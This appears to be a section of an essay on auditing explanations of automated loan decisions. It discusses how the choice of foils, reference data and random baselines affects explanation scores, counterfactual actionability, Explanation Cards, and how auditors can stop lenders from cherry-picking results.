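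The choice of background data can hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. If everyone in the background data has the same sex as the applicant, SHAP will attribute nothing to her sex, however much the model uses it. An auditor should therefore choose the background data, or at least inspect them.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for instance by measuring whether it treats groups differently. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, but the tests wouldn't tell an applicant why the model declined her. Bordt and colleagues accept that some direct tests may resemble explanation methods, and say that what matters is who designs them. So an examiner could still use contrastive explanations, provided she chose the foils and reference cases herself.

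### Changes that an applicant can't make

Even with the right foil, a counterfactual may be impossible to act on. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who learns that she needs a higher income might take a better-paid job, but changing jobs would reset her length of employment, and the lender could refuse her again. If she waited for a raise in her current job, her income and length of employment would both increase, so she might need less extra income than the explanation suggested.

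The "nearest" change also depends on how the lender scales its features. One lender's data might make a year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income, while another's might make it equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders could then recommend different changes to the same person, and neither scale would reflect how hard the changes are for her.

A search for the easiest change might pass over features that can't change, such as race, and so hide that the decision largely depended on them. Worse, the applicant might believe that she had control over the outcome. Barocas and colleagues suggest that a list of principal reasons should perhaps highlight the features that are hard or impossible to change. An evaluator should therefore leave such features out when testing advice, but include them when checking for discrimination.

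A lender could give more realistic advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues would at least require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

### Cards that state the limits

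Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) partly address the problem of discretion in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg worked on both this paper and the 2022 one. An *Explanation Card* accompanies an explanation and states which conclusions the reader can draw from it.

Their example is a loan refusal by a decision tree trained on German data. The card advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that this will work as long as her savings stay above that amount and she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a new job or more dependants might change the decision. The card also describes similar applicants who would get the same advice. Günther and colleagues prove that, under their formal definition, a counterfactual gives no information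 about the model's behaviour if it holds neither for small changes to the counterfactual nor for applicants close to the original applicant.

For the declined applicant, a card could state that the model would approve her if she had neither high debt nor a short history, whether or not she has missed payments, and that correcting only the debt or only the history isn't enough. However, Günther and colleagues assume a decision with two outcomes, so the hypothetical lender would have to add a line naming the foil. The lender would also still choose which counterfactual to put on the card, although a poor choice would be easier to notice. Günther and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether applicants misread explanations less often with a card.

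*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes replacing post-hoc explanations altogether. Experts, legal authorities or auditors would specify a network of variables and probabilities in advance, and a language model's conclusions about a benefits claim, for example, would have to pass through it. The claimant could then dispute a particular step in the reasoning. The system has not been tested, and even fully open reasoning would need a foil, as the loan model does.

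### What to fix before calculating a score

Many people who use explanations have no settled way to evaluate them. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer.

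Moshkovitz and colleagues also propose a five-point checklist for research papers: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that matches the goal, a concrete application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. An auditor could adapt it by settling the following points before anyone sees a score. Steps marked "inference" in the last column follow from the loan example rather than from a published recommendation.

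| What to fix | Entry for the loan model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks, and why | A refused applicant who wants to know why she did not get the loan | Moshkovitz and colleagues, who want researchers to specify what they explain and to whom |
| Available outcomes | Decline, referral and approval | Barocas and colleagues, who warn against assuming two outcomes |
| Outcome foil, and who chose it | Approval, chosen by the auditor | Inference, from the lender's conflict of interest |
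| Reference case | An applicant with no adverse features | Bordt and colleagues, on the effect of reference data |
| Metric, and why it fits | The fall in decline's share of the combined probability of decline and approval, which referral can't affect | Moshkovitz and colleagues, on matching the test to the goal |
| Random comparison | The average score of a feature picked at random | Inference |
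| Other reasonable foils | Referral | Inference |

For a counterfactual explanation, the auditor should also record the distance measure, the features that may change and, as on an Explanation Card, the conditions under which the change still works.

We can apply this plan to three explanations that each name one feature. An explanation's score is how much the share of "decline" falls when we set its feature to 0, so a higher score is better.

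| Explanation | Foil: approval | Foil: referral |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Missed payments | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Short history | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Random feature, on average | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The short history scores 0.12 when the foil is approval, clearly better than a random feature, and 0.09 when the foil is referral, only half as well as a random feature. Without the last row, 0.12 would look like a poor score and 0.09 only slightly worse. Scores can be larger for referral because the margin is so narrow that removing one feature is enough to reverse it. High debt does no better than a random feature with either foil, even though it contributes most to the decline score.

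A random comparison also guards against explanations that only look reasonable. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

The auditor shouldn't average the two columns. An excellent explanation of why the model did not approve someone can still score badly when the foil is referral. Readers can see from the low score which question the explanation doesn't answer.

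### Do more foils give the lender more numbers to choose from?

Someone might object that every extra foil gives the lender another score to advertise. The lender could publish only the result for approval if its software cited the short history, or only the result for referral if the software cited missed payments. If it could also choose among several reference cases and metrics, almost any explanation might score well on some combination.

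But a lender that has to report only one number can already try every foil in private and publish the best result, and readers will never know about the others. The auditor can prevent this by naming the main foil in advance and publishing the scores for all the foils on the list. Both steps are necessary, because without a main foil the lender could still direct readers to its best score.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends offering an applicant several counterfactuals. A lender that does this should label each one with its foil.

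The objection is more serious when there are too many foils to report. The auditor of the loan model can report both foils, but the auditor of a model with hundreds of outcomes needs a rule for deciding which ones are reasonable. The rule could include only outcomes that would have made a practical difference to the person. People could still disagree about which outcomes qualify, so the auditor should publish the rule with the scores. A lender that knows the foils and reference cases in advance could also tune its software to do well on them, which is a good reason to keep some reference cases secret until the test.
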